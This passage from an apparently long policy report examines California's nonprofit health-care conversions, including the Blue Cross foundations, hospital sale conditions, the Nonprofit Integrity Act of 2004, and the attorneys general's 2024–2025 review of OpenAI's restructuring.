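The compromise was to create two foundations. One held the stock, and the old directors kept a majority on its board. Most of the money would eventually go to the other, which had an independent majority.

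| | California Endowment | California HealthCare Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | Western Foundation for Health Improvement | Western Health Partnerships |
| Board at the start | Majority of new, independent directors | Majority of former Blue Cross directors |
| Tax status | 501(c)(3), for charities | 501(c)(4), for social welfare organisations |
| Politics | Limits that apply to all 501(c)(3) charities | No political activity or lobbying |
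| WellPoint stock after the conversion | None | 80.4 percent of the company |
| Assets around 2007 | $3.5 billion | $850 million |

Three search firms managed the selection of the independent directors under the corporations commissioner's oversight. Bell called the scheme complex, but its advantage was that neither the company nor a politician simply picked the board. Bell recommended that other states use a single type of foundation, under section 501(c)(3), with entirely new directors, and the scheme did not meet that standard.

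WellPoint's *California Blue Cross License Addendum* (1997), which replaced a similar 1996 agreement, contains the association's terms. WellPoint would automatically lose the Blue Cross name if former Blue Cross directors no longer held a majority on the HealthCare Foundation's board at any time before 20 May 2001. It would also lose the name if the state gained authority over the foundation, including over its choice of directors, beyond the attorney general's usual powers and the undertakings Blue Cross had already given. The company would have 10 days after learning of a change in the board's majority, or 40 days after learning of new state authority, to ask the other Blue Cross plans for a waiver.

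WellPoint's lawyers, Reed & Davidson, listed the State of California among the special interests that such provisions should prevent from gaining control. A trademark owner can reasonably want its licensees to stay independent, but these terms penalized the charity for improving its own board. If the charity had replaced too many of the old directors, WellPoint could have lost its name, and the foundation's shares would probably have fallen sharply in value.

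The foundation later negotiated a way to avoid the rule about old directors. In California HealthCare Foundation's *Amendment No. 1 to the Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement*, the association agreed to waive the rule if the foundation gave up its voting power sooner. To have an independent board, the foundation therefore had to give up some of its influence over WellPoint earlier.

### Shares without a shareholder's power

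The California HealthCare Foundation owned 80.4 percent of WellPoint but did not have a majority owner's usual control. The foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) required it to transfer shares to a trustee, Wilmington Trust, whenever its holding outside the trust exceeded a set share of WellPoint's votes. That limit was 50 percent until May 1999, 20 percent until May 2001 and about 5 percent after that. A separate voting agreement covered the shares outside the trust, except for about 5 percent of the company, which the foundation could vote freely.

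The trustee had almost no discretion. It had to vote for the directors nominated through WellPoint's procedures, and against removing any director except for fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse. On most other questions, it split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. The foundation kept the dividends and could tell the trustee to sell. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, appoints the board of its company.

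The foundation also faced limits on selling its shares. Under WellPoint's *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997), when the foundation asked for a registered public sale, the company could first buy the shares at their average recent market price. WellPoint paid the costs of registered sales, but it had to arrange only one a year, and only if it involved at least $75 million of stock. Some of these terms probably helped the foundation too, because selling many shares at once would have lowered the price of those it still held.

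Despite the limits, the foundation sold quickly. Its stake had fallen to 43 percent by June 1997. In April 1998 it planned to sell another 7 million shares for about $470 million, which would leave it with 33 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998). At that price the remaining shares were worth about $1.5 billion, so the foundation would have lost about $150 million if the stock fell 10 percent. That is roughly twelve times what the HealthCare Foundation gave in California health grants in 1999.

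A foundation that holds stock in the converted insurer has a conflict of interest even if its directors have no personal ties to the company. The voting trust agreement for WellPoint stock states that the foundation wants its investment "to be as valuable as possible". But a health charity may also want to fund research into insurers' refusals to pay claims, or a campaign to limit premiums. If the campaign succeeds, WellPoint's profits fall and the charity has less to spend, so even honest directors might prefer a safer grant, such as a new clinic. Premera's proposed rule against activities that might harm insurers would have made it a legal duty to avoid grants like the campaign.

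Cash removes the conflict at once, but may leave the foundation poorer. Colorado's foundation received $155 million from Anthem, a mutual that had no shares to give, and held $162 million around 2007. Missouri's received stock that *Governing* valued at about $400 million, and by 2007 it had about $1.2 billion. Missouri's foundation was lucky in its timing, and a fall in insurance stocks would have reversed the comparison. WellPoint's *Voting Trust Agreement* (2002) also restricted the foundation's votes after WellPoint bought the Missouri company. A sensible compromise for most foundations is to take stock, which protects them against a low valuation, and sell it over a few years on a schedule they control.

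### The tax rules

A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code is either a public charity or a private foundation. Only private foundations must meet the 5 percent minimum payout, and they can count reasonable administrative costs towards it. They must also follow strict rules against dealing with insiders. Neither kind of charity can take part in election campaigns.

Section 501(c)(4), which Blue Cross proposed for its single foundation in 1994, is much less restrictive. Bell compared the proposed foundation to the National Rifle Association and Common Cause, which exist largely to influence politics. It could have contributed to campaigns and sponsored ballot initiatives, and its conflict-of-interest rules would have been much weaker. This freedom is useful to a foundation that wants to change health policy, but Blue Cross's old directors could also have used it to benefit WellPoint.

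The California plan probably had a legitimate reason to put the 80.4 percent stake in a 501(c)(4) organisation, the HealthCare Foundation, despite the looser rules for that status. Federal tax law generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from keeping more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock for long. The regulators added the missing protections to the HealthCare Foundation's charter, which barred it from lobbying or taking part in politics, required it to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for 501(c)(3) foundations, and prohibited changes to these terms without the attorney general's approval.

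The complete ban on lobbying prevented the foundation from lobbying even for wider insurance coverage. The Endowment's status allowed it to do more policy work. Its president later described a shift from paying for services to supporting advocacy, in an interview cited in *The Role of Healthcare Conversion Foundations in Investing in Population Health* (Balio, Galler and Meit, 2024).

The two foundations also committed to giving at least $150 million in grants in 1996 and 5 percent of their combined assets each year after that. In 1999 the Endowment gave about $103 million in California health grants, by Ferris and Graddy's count, or roughly 3 percent of its $3.5 billion in assets. That figure excludes administrative costs and any other grants, so it doesn't prove that the Endowment missed the target, but a regulator would have reason to ask whether it did.

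### How many foundations exist and what they achieve

Grantmakers In Health (2021) counted 303 health conversion foundations in 44 states and the District of Columbia. Together they held almost $40 billion, a figure based mainly on tax filings for 2018. Grantmakers In Health (2025) has since done a new census but charges outsiders $199 for the results, so the 2021 count is the latest freely available.

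The total of 303 includes foundations that grew out of sales to other nonprofits, so not all of them came from for-profit conversions. Hospitals and health systems account for 83 percent of the total, and health plans for 14 percent. The median foundation had $54.1 million. Nine had more than $1 billion each, and the largest, the California Endowment, had $3.8 billion. About half were public charities, which have no minimum payout, and only 3 percent had the 501(c)(4) status that Blue Cross of California wanted.

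Most of the growth in the number of foundations came before 2014. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's report in 2000 covered 122 foundations with $15.6 billion, and its *Survey of Foundations Emerging From Health Care Conversions* (2003) reported 165 with $16.4 billion. Another census, *Health legacy foundations* (2014), found 306 with $26.2 billion. The slight drop to 303 by 2021 may come from differences in what each census included.

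Much less is known about whether the money improves health. The consulting firm LECG, in a 2003 review quoted in Managed Care, found a "notable lack" of systematic analysis of how well the foundations' grants worked. Aaron Dorfman, who headed a group that monitors philanthropy, complained of "a lot of mediocre funding of status-quo health programs". Thomas David of California Wellness said new foundations make their worst mistakes early, when they are under pressure to spend before they have enough staff or a clear mission. His foundation committed $60 million over ten years to preventing youth violence, and one of the coalitions it funded, in Fresno, was not equipped for the work and faltered.

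Balio and colleagues provide better evidence on spending, using tax filings from 2011 to 2021 for 51 private foundations that came from hospitals or health systems. The foundations made $382 million in grants in 2021. Over the whole period, they gave an average of $20.21 a year per resident of the areas they served, in 2023 dollars, but the median was $7.42. Foundations that served at least one rural or small-town county averaged $32.97, compared with $10.09 for those that served only metropolitan areas. A conversion foundation may therefore matter most in places with few other sources of charitable money.

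Combining these figures with earlier research, Balio and colleagues conclude that the foundations spend on a similar scale to tax-exempt hospitals' community benefits, the free care and other services they provide in return for their exemption. But much of a hospital's community benefit is treatment for people who can't pay, while foundations tend to support prevention and social programmes. A patient who loses access to free surgery after a hospital is sold gains little from an anti-smoking campaign that costs the same. The study also left out public charities and foundations that came from health plans, including both of California's Blue Cross foundations, and it measured what foundations spent, not whether people became healthier.

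Gary Mendoza, who negotiated the California settlement, thought foundations could do more for the public than nonprofit insurers, because an insurer that does much charitable work puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Dorfman, despite his complaints, agreed that a well-run foundation could leave a community better off, since many nonprofit plans had provided little more community benefit than their for-profit successors. This argument is strongest for a plan that had already stopped behaving like a charity and weaker for a hospital that still treated many people free of charge, because the foundation has more to replace.

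## Supervision after approval and the Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004

When a for-profit company buys a nonprofit hospital, the sale proceeds stay in charity, but the buyer takes control of services such as the emergency room. California's attorney general therefore usually approves a sale on condition that the buyer keeps certain services open for a number of years. These conditions have been hard to enforce, especially when the hospital is losing money. Organizations that remain charities, including conversion foundations, are subject to separate rules, which the state tightened in 2004 with the Nonprofit Integrity Act.

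### The usual conditions on hospitals

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Surviving the AG Conversion Process*, a law firm's guide for hospital managers, lists the conditions that most buyers can expect for five to ten years after a sale. The buyer must keep running a general acute care hospital and maintain the services the attorney general considers essential, such as emergency care. It must also provide a minimum amount of charity care and community programmes, treat patients on Medicare and Medi-Cal, and make any capital investments it promised in the contract. The California Attorney General's Office still attaches conditions to even quite small sales. In October 2026 it conditionally approved the transfer of a 52-bed nonprofit nursing home to affiliates of the Ensign Group, a listed company, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Conditionally Approves Sale of St. Elizabeth Care Center* (2026).

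The buyer must also send the attorney general a compliance report every year. This is an improvement on the 1990s conversions that GAO studied, in which for-profit boards monitored their own compliance. But the buyer still writes the report, so the attorney general may depend on patients, staff or local officials to learn what it leaves out.

A buyer that wants to drop a service early has to ask the attorney general to amend the conditions. If it stops without asking, the attorney general can sue under section 5926 of the Corporations Code for an order to restore the service. California's unfair competition law adds civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

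### The Verity bankruptcy

Daughters of Charity Health System, a Catholic nonprofit, ran six California hospitals that served mostly low-income patients. Prime Healthcare Services, a for-profit chain, offered to buy them but withdrew in March 2015 because of the conditions set by Kamala Harris, then the attorney general. California Healthline's *Suit Aims To Limit Calif. AG's Power Over Not-for-Profit Hospital Sales* reports that Prime then sued to limit the attorney general's power to impose such conditions.

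That December, Harris approved on similar terms a restructuring backed by the investment firm BlueMountain Capital Management. Five of the six hospitals had to stay open for ten years, and all of them had to keep treating Medi-Cal patients, according to California Healthline. The system took the name Verity and remained a nonprofit. The conditions of the approval were written to bind "any and all current and future owners".

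Verity filed for bankruptcy on 31 August 2018, less than three years into the ten-year period. It arranged to sell two of the hospitals, O'Connor and St. Louise, to Santa Clara County for $235 million. Verity's bankers had emailed more than 170 potential buyers, but nobody else bid. The county could back out unless the court released it from the 2015 conditions, 21 at one hospital and 22 at the other. Xavier Becerra, Harris's successor, waived five of them for the county, including those on charity care and pensions, but maintained that the rest still applied.

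Judge Ernest Robles ruled for the county that December. His *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, 2018) begins with a mistake by Becerra's office. Five days before the hearing, the office had filed a response stating that it did "not object to the sale" given the conditions as it had clarified them. At the hearing, it called the response "inartfully drafted" and said it did object to a sale without the conditions. Robles held that the office had given up its objection and refused to consider testimony about what the response had meant.

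Robles then explained why the county would have won anyway. Federal bankruptcy law lets a court sell property free of another party's interest if other applicable law, here California's, allows it. Robles treated the conditions as an interest in the hospitals because they required whoever owned the buildings to pay for particular services. He found that state law allowed the sale because California's hospital statute did not cover sales to a county, so Becerra had no authority to review it. Section 5926 lets the attorney general enforce conditions "to the fullest extent provided by law", but Becerra could not identify a law that bound a later owner in this situation. Robles added that the statute was meant to keep charitable hospitals from losing their charitable character, and that counties already have a legal duty to care for poor residents.

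A for-profit buyer could not have relied on all of this reasoning, because it would have needed the attorney general's consent and had no such duty to the poor. But if conditions are an interest in property, any buyer of a bankrupt hospital can at least ask a court to remove them. Becerra objected that bankruptcy should not be a way to evade responsibility for patients, according to *Attorney General Becerra* (California Attorney General's Office, 2019). The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the bankruptcy court refused to suspend the sale and a federal district judge declined to halt it.

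A private company, Strategic Global Management (SGM), agreed to buy Verity's four remaining hospitals. It accepted a list of conditions in advance and could withdraw if the attorney general added substantially different ones that the court did not remove. In November 2019 Robles freed the sale from the added conditions, and Becerra waived his right to appeal. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Memorandum of Decision (1) Finding That SGM Is Obligated to Promptly Close* (2019), Verity was losing about $450,000 a day and SGM had to complete the purchase promptly. SGM missed the 5 December deadline. According to a later decision by the same court, Verity cancelled the contract and sought permission to close St. Vincent, one of the four hospitals, saying there was no buyer for it. The disputed conditions cannot explain the sale's failure, because the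 court had already removed them.

Prime then returned to buy St. Francis Medical Center, near Los Angeles, for more than $350 million. Becerra set 21 conditions, and Verity challenged three of them as too burdensome, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Verity Gets Green Light to Sell Los Angeles Hospital Out of Bankruptcy*. On 12 August 2020 Robles granted Verity's motion to free Prime from those conditions and to find that Becerra had abused his discretion by imposing them.

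The two sides settled the next day, on terms set out in Verity Health System's *Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion for the Entry of an Order*. Prime would provide $9.35 million a year in charity care and spend about $1.6 million a year on community programmes, which it could pay for entirely with grants. Becerra dropped the third condition, which would have required Prime to maintain an affiliation agreement. The commitments run for six fiscal years, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Becerra Reaches Settlement with Verity Health on Conditions of Transfer* (2020), so the charity care comes to about $56 million.

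The settlement also required Robles to withdraw his ruling, and he did. His replacement order treats the disputed conditions as an interest in property, but only for this sale, and preserves the attorney general's right to enforce the other conditions in state court. Becerra did not concede the legal point. No appeals court decided in either of the private sales whether a for-profit buyer can use bankruptcy to shed an attorney general's conditions. The threat of such a ruling still gives a buyer leverage, particularly if the hospital would otherwise close.

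### Seton Coastside's emergency room

AHMC Healthcare, a for-profit chain, bought two other Verity hospitals in 2020, Seton Medical Center in Daly City and the much smaller Seton Coastside in Moss Beach. AHMC agreed to maintain their services until 13 December 2025. It closed Coastside's emergency room on 1 April 2024, leaving that part of the San Mateo County coast without one.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in October 2024. According to his office's *Complaint for Specific Performance, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AHMC blamed storm damage, but state building inspectors had found the building fit for immediate occupancy in March 2023. AHMC suspended Coastside's licence in December 2023. It then got the state's public health department to approve a temporary closure of the emergency room, without telling the department about the conditions or asking the attorney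 general to amend them. Bonta also accused AHMC of closing the heart-treatment laboratories at Seton Medical Center and giving up its certification as a stroke centre.

AHMC called the claim that it was merely making cosmetic improvements "false and misleading" in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *California sues 2nd hospital in a week*. It also said that the hospital would have faced closure if AHMC had not bought it. The courts may accept this explanation. But if Bonta's account is right, one state agency approved a closure without knowing that the closure broke a promise to another agency. Listing the conditions on the hospital's licence would be a simple way to prevent that.

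The emergency room was still closed on 4 December 2025, nine days before the conditions expired, according to a county staff report reproduced in Coastside Buzz's *AHMC Seton Healthcare Explains Coastside Clinic Opening Delays*. The lawsuit was also unresolved. County supervisors voted 3–1, with one abstention, to send Bonta a letter asking for a settlement that protected the county's claims. One aim was to extend AHMC's obligations to make up for the time the emergency room had been closed, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. David Canepa, who voted against the letter, said there was no evidence that AHMC itself had caused the delay.

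Extending the obligations would make sense, because otherwise an owner whose obligations end on a fixed date can break them and wait for them to expire while the case is in court. The civil penalties may be too small to discourage this. If a court counted each day from the closure until the conditions expired as one violation, the basic penalty would be about $1.6 million. The county had more financial leverage over AHMC, because it had lent the company $10 million for earthquake protection and would forgive the loan only if AHMC kept services running at both hospitals.

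Courts can act faster when a service is about to end. Rady Children's Hospital in San Diego had agreed to maintain its gender-affirming care as one condition of a merger with another nonprofit. Bonta sued after the hospital announced on 20 January 2026 that it would stop providing certain treatments, according to the complaint (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 11 February a judge ordered the hospital to continue the care, except for surgery, until a hearing on 10 March, according to The UCSD Guardian (2026). But the hospital had begun turning away some new patients in July 2025, about six months before the lawsuit.

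### What the Nonprofit Integrity Act requires

Conditions like these apply only to the deals in which the attorney general imposed them, while the Nonprofit Integrity Act (Senate Bill 1262) applies to continuing charities across California. The act arose separately from the Blue Cross conversions. According to the law firm Adler & Colvin, it followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom and was partly a counterpart to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 federal law on company accounts and audits. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says the act's fundraising rules responded to a series of scandals in California.

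Attorney General Bill Lockyer sponsored the act, which took effect on 1 January 2005. Venable's *California Enacts Sweeping Governance Reforms for Nonprofits* (2004) explains that it amended the existing law under which charities register with the attorney general and file financial reports. The act does not require charities to seek approval to convert, set a test for the price, or regulate where the proceeds go. It exempts hospitals and licensed health plans from its audit requirements, although these organisations had led California to pass its conversion laws.

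A charity must register within 30 days of first receiving any money or other property. Educational institutions, hospitals, cemeteries and religious organisations are exempt from registration and the audit rules. Charities based in other states must register if they do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes.

A registered charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more in a year must have an independent accountant audit its financial statements. Government grants don't count toward that figure if the charity has to account for how it used them, according to the California Registry of Charitable Trusts' official summary, *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act*. Adler & Colvin says donated goods do count. An accounting firm that also does other work for the charity must follow federal standards on auditor independence.

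If the charity is a corporation, its board must also appoint an audit committee, which can have as few as one member and can include outsiders. It cannot include staff, the chief executive, the finance chief or anyone with a material financial interest in a business that deals with the charity. Members of the finance committee must make up less than half of the audit committee and cannot chair it. These limits keep the people who prepare or supervise the accounts from controlling the audit.

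The audit committee recommends which auditor to hire or dismiss and may negotiate the fee. It discusses the charity's finances with the auditor, decides whether to accept the audit, and approves any other work by the accounting firm. *California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004* (Silk and Fei, 2005) notes that committee members cannot be paid more for this work than directors receive for serving on the board.

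The pay rule covers far more organisations, because it has no revenue threshold and applies even to hospitals and universities. The board or an authorised committee must approve the pay and benefits of the chief executive and the finance chief as "just and reasonable" when it hires them, when it renews their contracts, and when it changes their pay, unless nearly all employees get the same change. Boards usually compare the pay with what similar organisations offer. Adler & Colvin put the cost of a custom salary survey at $5,000 to $15,000, but a board can look up competitors' tax filings instead. The act doesn't cover other employees, even those who earn more than the chief executive.

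Charities that have to register must make any audited accounts public within nine months of the end of the financial year, even if the act did not require the audit. The accounts must stay available for three years, either on a website or both at the charity's offices and by mail on request. The auditor's letter to management stays confidential.

The fundraising rules are the longest part of the act. A charity must control the fundraising that others do on its behalf and have a written contract with any commercial fundraiser. The contract must disclose the fundraiser's fee and the most the fundraiser may pay anyone, such as a celebrity, to attend or endorse an event. The charity can cancel the contract without penalty within 10 days, and after that with 30 days' notice. The fundraiser must notify the attorney general at least 10 days before a campaign, except in emergencies, pass on each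 donation within five working days, and keep its records for 10 years. The act also bans several deceptive practices, such as exaggerating how much a charity will receive. The attorney general can seek civil penalties or revoke a registration.

### A charity with $3 million in revenue

Suppose a California charitable corporation runs job-training programmes and takes in $3 million a year. Half comes from government grants, and the charity has to report how it spends all of the grant money. Only the other $1.5 million counts towards the audit threshold.

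| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Register within 30 days of first receiving assets | Yes |
| Have an independent audit | No, because countable revenue is below $2 million |
| Appoint an audit committee | No, for the same reason |
| Approve the chief executive's and finance chief's pay | Yes |
| Publish audited accounts | Only if it has an audit anyway |
| Follow the fundraising rules | Yes |

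If the government did not require an accounting for $500,000 of the grants, countable revenue would reach $2 million and the charity would need an audit and an audit committee. A donation of equipment worth $500,000 would have the same effect. If only the terms of a grant required an audit, the charity would have to publish the result but would not need an audit committee.

Adler & Colvin point out that most grant-making foundations with $50 million in assets have revenue well below the $2 million audit threshold, because only the gain on a sale of shares counts as revenue. The median health conversion foundation has only slightly more in assets, so a typical one in California could be exempt from the audit requirement in most years. It could easily exceed the threshold in a year when it sells shares that have risen sharply since the conversion.

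### Critics and supporters

Pete Manzo, writing for a group that monitors philanthropy, called the bill a "remarkable missed opportunity" shortly before the governor signed it. He argued that it would burden small and medium-sized charities while leaving out hospitals, universities and private schools, which received most of the nonprofit sector's revenue. Charities already struggled to find volunteers for their finance committees, and many would now need different people for an audit committee. The bill also did not require charities to disclose their transactions with directors and officers, which he said were easy to hide in tax filings and audits. This seems the most serious omission for anyone worried about private inurement.

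Some of these criticisms conflict. Lockyer first set the audit threshold at $500,000, then raised it to $2 million after nonprofits objected. Some witnesses wanted $5 million because they thought too few accountants were qualified to audit charities. Manzo noted that many management experts recommended audits for charities with more than $300,000 to $500,000, so raising the threshold reduced the burden on charities but also weakened the bill. By then legislators had amended the bill nine times. The California Association of Nonprofits' policy council still urged a veto, as did the San Jose Mercury News, which had investigated abuses by charities.

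Lockyer argued that the bill's independent audits would help both boards and his office spot problems, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *States Propose New Accountability Regulations for Nonprofit Groups* (2004). Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) reported that supporters also expected the bill to increase donors' confidence and direct a larger share of the money raised by professional fundraisers to charity. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed it but told the state Senate that he would recommend changes if it created too much bureaucracy, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *Sarbanes for Nonprofits*.

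There is little evidence of who was right. Most of the commentary consists of predictions made in 2004 and 2005. The audit rule probably had limited reach, since Adler & Colvin expected the threshold to exclude the vast majority of charities. This also weakens the complaint about its burden, at least for small organisations. The rules on pay and fundraising apply much more widely, but a board can approve an excessive salary and record that it is reasonable. To judge the act's effect, a researcher would need to compare the number of abuses before and after 2005, but the comparison could mislead because better audits might uncover more abuses.

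### The attorneys who supervise charities

Manzo's strongest criticism was that the act gave the attorney general more information without more people to read it. He reported that 12 attorneys oversaw more than 90,000 charities in 2004, or about 7,500 each. An attorney who spent 1,800 hours a year overseeing charities could give each one about 14 minutes. The office had also warned that it might lay off junior lawyers, though Manzo suspected that the warning was a tactic in labour negotiations.

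These figures are more than twenty years old and cover only one state. They also somewhat overstate the problem, because most charities never need a lawyer's attention, and published accounts let donors and journalists do some of the checking. Adler & Colvin call the office's efforts to explain the act, including statewide training and detailed online guidance, unprecedented. For such a small office, helping honest charities comply may be a better use of time than searching thousands of filings for dishonest ones.

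Monitoring hospital conditions is more manageable. If six facilities a year accept conditions that last five to ten years, the office has 30 to 60 sets to monitor at a time. It can read that many annual reports, but a report may arrive months after an emergency room has closed. Regular checks with the state's health regulators and local ambulance services would give the office earlier warning. In the Seton case, the county's emergency medical agency knew within days that the hospital had stopped taking certain heart-attack patients.

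## The review of OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its charity's control of the company behind ChatGPT. It dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the charity still appointed the company's directors and owned 26 percent of its shares. Outside groups had disagreed about whether the charity should sell control at full price or keep it.

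### A charity in charge of a capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its certificate of incorporation said its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes, using the phrase California's courts use for charitable assets. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and cloud companies added computing credits and discounts worth more than $100 million.

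By 2019 OpenAI expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to provide that much, so the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into a new for-profit partnership that it controlled. Investors and employees could share the profits only up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

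The 2019 transfer was itself a conversion, since it moved most of a charity's business into for-profit use, but officials gave it little attention. OpenAI later maintained that it had reported the change to California's attorney general, citing an annual filing dated November 2020, more than a year and a half after the announcement.

In 2020 the nonprofit also rewrote its statement of purpose. It dropped its original promise to seek to make its technology open source "when applicable" and gave its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

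The nonprofit's board had the legal power to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but in November 2023 it could not make its choice last. It dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees supported him, Microsoft (the largest investor) pressed for his return, and he was soon back in charge with a changed board.

### The December 2024 plan and the law that applied

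By late 2024, OpenAI wanted far more capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares. It planned to turn its for-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares, at a value set by financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

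Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news reports of OpenAI's planned restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

Neither California nor Delaware had a conversion statute that covered an AI developer. Bonta relied on California's general law on supervising charities, which also applies to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. It lets the attorney general demand documents and question people under oath. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A spokesman for Jennings said that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according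 to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the financial adviser Moelis & Company.

Either attorney general would probably have had to sue to stop the plan, but the threat of a lawsuit gave them considerable leverage because a delay could put OpenAI's funding at risk. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that reportedly turned the money into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. OpenAI later acknowledged that its recent investments depended on "near-term structure changes".

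### The precedent of Blue Cross and Health Net

In January 2025, a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation, sent Bonta a letter asking him to treat OpenAI as California had treated its health insurers. The foundation's press release about the letter, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), names Blue Cross of California and Health Net as precedents.

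Some members of the coalition knew these cases well. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, had fought the Blue Cross restructuring in the 1990s while working at Consumers Union. The California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation exist because of the two conversions, and the heads of both signed the letter. The coalition did not oppose every conversion. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, wanted the assets "properly accounted for" and an independent body to receive them, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

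On 9 April more than fifty organisations filed a formal petition. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) refers to the health conversions of the 1990s only in general terms and bases its legal case on the charitable trust doctrine. The coalition argued that because OpenAI's founders had organised it solely for charity, everything it built before 2019, including its research and its team of scientists, belonged to a charitable trust. It argued that the 2019 transfer was tolerable only because the nonprofit's board kept control, that the events of 2023 had shown this control did not work, and that the new plan would remove even the formal control.

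The coalition also explained why a PBC was a poor substitute for a charity. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors owe no duty to the public, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not an attorney general, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests.

The coalition petitioned Bonta to investigate and then sue. It wanted a court to block the restructuring until there was a full accounting of OpenAI's assets, and it wanted all the charitable assets to go to charities fully independent of the company. It also wanted any valuation to include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and to reach at least $97.4 billion, the amount a group of investors led by Musk had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February.

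The minimum was open to challenge because Musk, who owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, might have bid to cause trouble or to raise the price OpenAI would have to pay. A rival's bid can still be evidence of value if the rival is able and willing to complete the purchase, but nobody tested Musk's offer.

The coalition's press release went further than the petition by describing "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets. That was the reported value of the whole company, including the stakes investors had bought. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* doesn't explain why the charity would own all of it. Some members of the coalition might also have hoped for grants from a new foundation, as many health groups did in the Blue Cross case. Neither point affects the legal argument, but both are reasons to want a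 valuation by someone outside the coalition.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI dropped the central part of its plan before it answered the petition. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and become a large shareholder. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. It still intended to replace the capped-profit structure with ordinary stock. In a letter to employees, Altman called this "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler" and wrote that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

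Ten days later, two law firms sent Bonta OpenAI's 13-page answer. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rejects the comparison with health insurers. It argues that the nonprofit was not converting, because it would survive, keep control and merely reorganise a company it already owned. It adds that the health-care cases relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI, such as section 5914 of the Corporations Code, part of California's hospital law.

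The second reason is weaker than it looks. The hospital law took effect only after the Blue Cross and Health Net conversions. In those cases, the regulator relied on older rules for health plans and on the charitable trust doctrine, which also applies to OpenAI. But the lawyers had a point about regulatory power, because AI developers, unlike health plans, did not need the state's approval to convert.

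The claim that nothing was converting resembles the arguments of the Blue Cross plans in California and St. Louis. OpenAI's position was better than theirs in one respect, because its certificate lets it pursue its mission by conducting AI research, and even the Missouri court that ruled against the St. Louis plan would have allowed a subsidiary that furthered the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. Whether OpenAI's company furthers the charity's purpose depends on how the company behaves, which was the subject of the dispute.

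The lawyers argued that the nonprofit had lost nothing. In 2019 it had exchanged its property for a capped stake in the new company, at a fair market value set by an independent appraiser, and it also had the right to profits above the caps. They said it still held both interests, which were now its main charitable assets. They described employees' shares as a cost of hiring the people who could carry out the mission. This is a serious answer to the charge of private inurement, because a charity may pay market rates for staff, but the lawyers gave no figure for the 2019 valuation in their reply.

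The lawyers also argued on practical grounds that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would develop AGI instead. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and many potential investors had refused to fund OpenAI because of its unusual structure. The lawyers may be right, and Blue Cross plans made the same kind of argument about capital. But OpenAI's need for capital is much easier to believe, since its computing costs were rising far faster than any insurer's expenses.

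Some of the reply was unfair to the coalition. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI had proposed this in December, and the plan was still in force when the coalition filed its petition.

### Control as the asset

A separate group argued that no payment could make up for the loss of control. Fortune reported that more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell and Stuart Russell, signed a letter to both attorneys general in April. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), pointed out that the charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only a means to that end.

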